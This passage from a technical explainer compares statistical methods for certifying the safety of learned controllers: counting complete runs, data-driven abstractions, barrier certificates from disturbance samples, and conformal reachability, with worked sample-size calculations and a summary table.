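After 299 runs without a failure, she can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 0.01. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the same formula, β = (1 − ε)^N, for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It also gives a version for tests with failures, under which the same claim takes 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail. As with transition counts, the engineer has to fix the number of runs beforehand. If she plans 299, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, her risk of a false claim can rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

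The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, because each run counts only as a success or a failure. The formula also holds under persistent wind and hidden state, as long as separate runs are independent. In the earlier example of lasting gusts, where one-step tests missed most of the risk, 299 complete runs would produce about 25 failures.

Those 299 runs contain 14,950 transitions. For the same guarantee, the lane abstraction needed 64,000 samples per cell, or 256,000 in total. Both totals grow in proportion to the horizon, and both grow about tenfold when the allowed failure probability falls by a factor of ten. But only the abstraction needs separate samples for every cell. With four variables and 20,736 cells, it needs 1.3 billion transitions, and the two-variable car-parking model used 200 million.

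Complete runs can also give a much tighter bound. For the car in the valley, the 1,000 successful runs alone give a lower bound of 0.997 on the success probability, at 95% confidence and for the starting states used, while the abstraction's first lower bound was 0.055.

### What the abstraction adds

Suppose the engineer draws starting offsets uniformly from the lane, and the car always crashes if it starts within a centimetre of either edge. These starts make up 0.5% of the total, so 299 runs show no failure about 22% of the time. The claim that p is below 0.01 is true, yet a car that starts at 1.995 is certain to crash. A sound abstraction reveals this danger because cell D contains the dangerous offsets, so its lower bound is zero. Testing many chosen offsets separately would still require a Lipschitz bound or a similar assumption to cover the untested ones.

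Recorded runs are enough to answer some further questions, such as how often the car strays beyond 1.5 metres, if the engineer divides β among the questions in advance. They provide no information about a longer horizon or a different mix of starting states. With an abstraction, a single confidence level covers every starting cell, horizon and requirement on the labels.

A new controller usually needs new runs, but Cloete and colleagues showed how to reuse an old bound for controllers that choose actions at random. If the new controller is never more than α times as likely as the old one to choose an action, its failure probability over T steps is at most α^T times the old bound. With an old bound of 0.01 and 50 steps, α = 1.05 gives 0.115, and α = 1.1 gives more than 1. The method doesn't work for a deterministic network whose output has changed, because no finite α exists.

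Per-action data avoid this problem, but they save data only after the engineer has tested many networks. With three steering inputs, the lane abstraction needs 768,000 transitions, the same number as 51 separate tests of 299 runs each. With 20,736 cells, the engineer would have to test more than 250,000 networks before the abstraction used less data than separate tests. For larger systems, a bound at every state is therefore a better reason to build an abstraction than reuse across networks.

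### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate gives a bound for many starting states without a grid. It is a function B of the continuous state that is small where runs start and large where the system is unsafe. B must never be negative, it must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from any safe state its average may rise by at most b in one step. Then

P(failure within h steps) ≤ B(x₀) + h · b.

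We can see why by freezing each run when it first becomes unsafe. The average of B after h steps is then at most B(x₀) + h · b. B is at least 1 for each failed run and never negative, so the failure probability is at most this average.

Suppose the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2 metres. The function B(x) = x²/4 equals 1 at the edges of the lane. Its average after one step is x²/16 + 0.01, so its largest average rise is b = 0.01, and the failure bound from the lane centre over 50 steps is 0.5. With B(x) = x⁴/16, the largest average rise is 0.00036 and the bound falls to 0.018, though the true failure probability is far below one in a billion.

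Better functions do not always close the gap, because b is the largest rise anywhere in the safe set, and the formula adds it at every step. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* compares both methods on a known system that starts within 0.25 of zero, moves only by normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, and has to stay in [−1, 1] for ten steps:

| Method | Lower bound on safety |
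|---|---|
| barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| barrier, degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| barrier, degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 0.8386 |
| barrier, neural network | 0.802 |
| interval Markov chain, 20 cells | 0.751 |
| interval Markov chain, 100 cells | 0.975 |
| true value | 0.9884 |

The barrier did better than the coarse grid but not the fine one. Its advantage is that the engineer solves one optimisation problem instead of one for every cell and step. That problem still grows with dimension, since a polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables and 3,003 in six, but a six-dimensional grid with 12 cells per axis would have nearly three million cells. Samari and colleagues point out that a failed search for a certificate proves nothing about the system.

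### Barriers from disturbance samples

Checking the average rise requires knowing both the dynamics and the noise distribution. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, March 2026) still requires the dynamics but not the noise distribution. The method looks for a function H that is positive on a certified set of states and at most zero outside the safe set. For every safe state and every recorded disturbance, H after one step must be at least 0.99 times its previous value. A disturbance that meets this condition keeps every certified state inside the certified set.

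If H has m adjustable coefficients, the number of disturbance samples must be at least

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m).

With confidence 1 − β, a system that starts anywhere in the certified set stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has m = 15 coefficients. With such a polynomial, guaranteeing a 0.99 probability of staying in the set for 50 steps, at 95% confidence, would take about 179,000 samples. This total covers the whole state space because, when the dynamics are known, the engineer can apply each recorded disturbance to every state.

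In the first example, ε = 0.01 gave a five-step bound of 0.9509 at 99.9% confidence. The certified set covered 65% of the safe set, compared with 45% for a certificate that had to hold under every possible disturbance. The calculation took nearly eight minutes, mostly in the optimiser, where the number of constraints grows with the number of samples. In a six-variable example, the certified set covered 97% of the safe set, but ε was 0.1, which gave a five-step bound of only 0.59.

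For a jet engine model, the certified set was empty for every ε up to 0.99. Wu and colleagues then used a second method, which limits the average rise, as in the B inequality, and estimates that average from samples. This method worked for the engine, but it guarantees only one step, and its confidence applies to each state separately. Because a run moves to a random next state, the engineer cannot simply chain these one-step guarantees.

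Their solver requires polynomial dynamics, and all their examples have them. A closed loop with a ReLU network is not polynomial, so the engineer would need another way to check the inequality. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) extend the approach to unlimited horizons, still with known dynamics. They first find a set that no possible disturbance can make the system leave, then use samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely. They prove that without such a set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state, provided that the safe set is closed and bounded and every disturbance in a known bounded set can occur.

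Barrier methods can also need Lipschitz constants when the dynamics are unknown. Wu, Wagner and colleagues note that earlier methods for stochastic systems needed them for both the dynamics and the barrier. They also question some of those methods' proofs, which apply a statistical bound for one fixed function to a function chosen using the data. A learned barrier can satisfy its condition on all the training data and violate it elsewhere. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes monitoring for such failures during operation, which can give evidence that a certificate is wrong but does not certify the controller beforehand.

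### Conformal reachability

*Conformal reachability* replaces the Lipschitz bound with measured prediction errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, published in February 2026, describes the following procedure:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state.
2. From a given start, apply the prediction network and the controller in turn to get a predicted path.
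3. Compare such paths with real runs, and choose error bands around the prediction wide enough for about 90% of new runs to stay inside them at every step.
4. Draw new starts and count how many have bands that avoid the unsafe set at every step.

The third step is conformal prediction. In one version, the researchers score each run by its largest weighted error over all steps. With 900 calibration runs, they take the 811th smallest score as the limit. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 901, so it falls within the limit with probability at least 811/901, or just over 0.90. This guarantee holds for any dynamics.

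In the other version, the researchers calibrate each step separately and divide the 10% error allowance among the steps. With 1,000 calibration runs, this version cannot produce finite bands when there are more than 100 steps, because each step's share of the allowance is then smaller than 1/1,001.

The researchers also trained controllers to keep these bands away from the unsafe set, and compared them with controllers from five other safe-learning methods in seven settings:

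- **Cart and pole:** the new controller had a useful guarantee through at least 50 steps, while none of the others had one beyond 20.
- **Lane following, with three state variables:** the new controller had the strongest guarantee.
- **Drone in two dimensions and drone in three dimensions:** two of the other methods had guarantees over similarly long horizons, but their drones had learned to stay almost in place.
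- **Drone in two dimensions with a nonlinear distance limit:** only one other method came close, again with a drone that stayed in place.
- **CarGoal, a navigation task with 72 dimensions:** the new controller again had the strongest guarantee.
- **HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot:** two of the other methods earned more reward but had weaker guarantees.

Most of these systems have more state variables than any that data-driven abstractions have handled, but the guarantee is weaker. The bound is the share of verified starts minus a sampling margin, multiplied by 0.9 for the bands and by 0.95 for the confidence. With 2,000 starts the margin is 0.030, so even if every start passes, the bound is 0.970 · 0.9 · 0.95, or about 0.83.

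The theorem also assumes that the bands contain 90% of runs from every fixed start, but calibration on random starts ensures this only on average across starts. The 10% of runs that leave the bands could all come from starts that passed the check. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 allows for this, and lowers the bound only slightly when most starts pass. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of reachable states. An interval MDP, by contrast, gives a bound for the worst start in each cell and keeps the confidence separate from the safety probability.

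For a finished controller, counting failures is usually better than using the error bands. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, they would support a safety probability of at least 0.997 at 95% confidence, for starts drawn from the same distribution and over the same horizon. The error bands are more useful during training, when the learning algorithm can use them to detect predicted paths that come too close to danger.

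### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with complete runs, even when an abstraction is planned. If the failure probability were 0.01, a test of 299 runs would produce ten or more failures only about once in 1,000 tests. A controller that fails that often needs retraining before anyone spends weeks collecting transitions.

An abstraction is worth computing when the system has few variables and the engineer needs a bound for every starting state. The factored version by Nazeri and colleagues requires less computation, but it works only if the noise is independent across coordinates and a valid Lipschitz bound is available for each coordinate. If the engineer knows the equations of motion, a barrier certificate is the better method to try first.

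| | Complete runs | Abstraction from data | Barrier from disturbance samples | Conformal reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | any number | up to four so far | up to six in the examples | up to 72 in the tests |
| Horizon | as long as the runs | finite or unlimited, but counts alone give no useful bound on staying safe forever | finite; unlimited with a set the system never leaves | as long as the calibration runs |
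| Access to the system | independent runs from the usual starts | transitions from every cell and a Lipschitz bound | equations of motion and recorded disturbances | independent runs for training and calibration |
| Bound at every state | no | yes | yes, within the certified set | no |
| If the controller changes | new runs | reuse per-action data | new calculation, same disturbances | new calibration runs |
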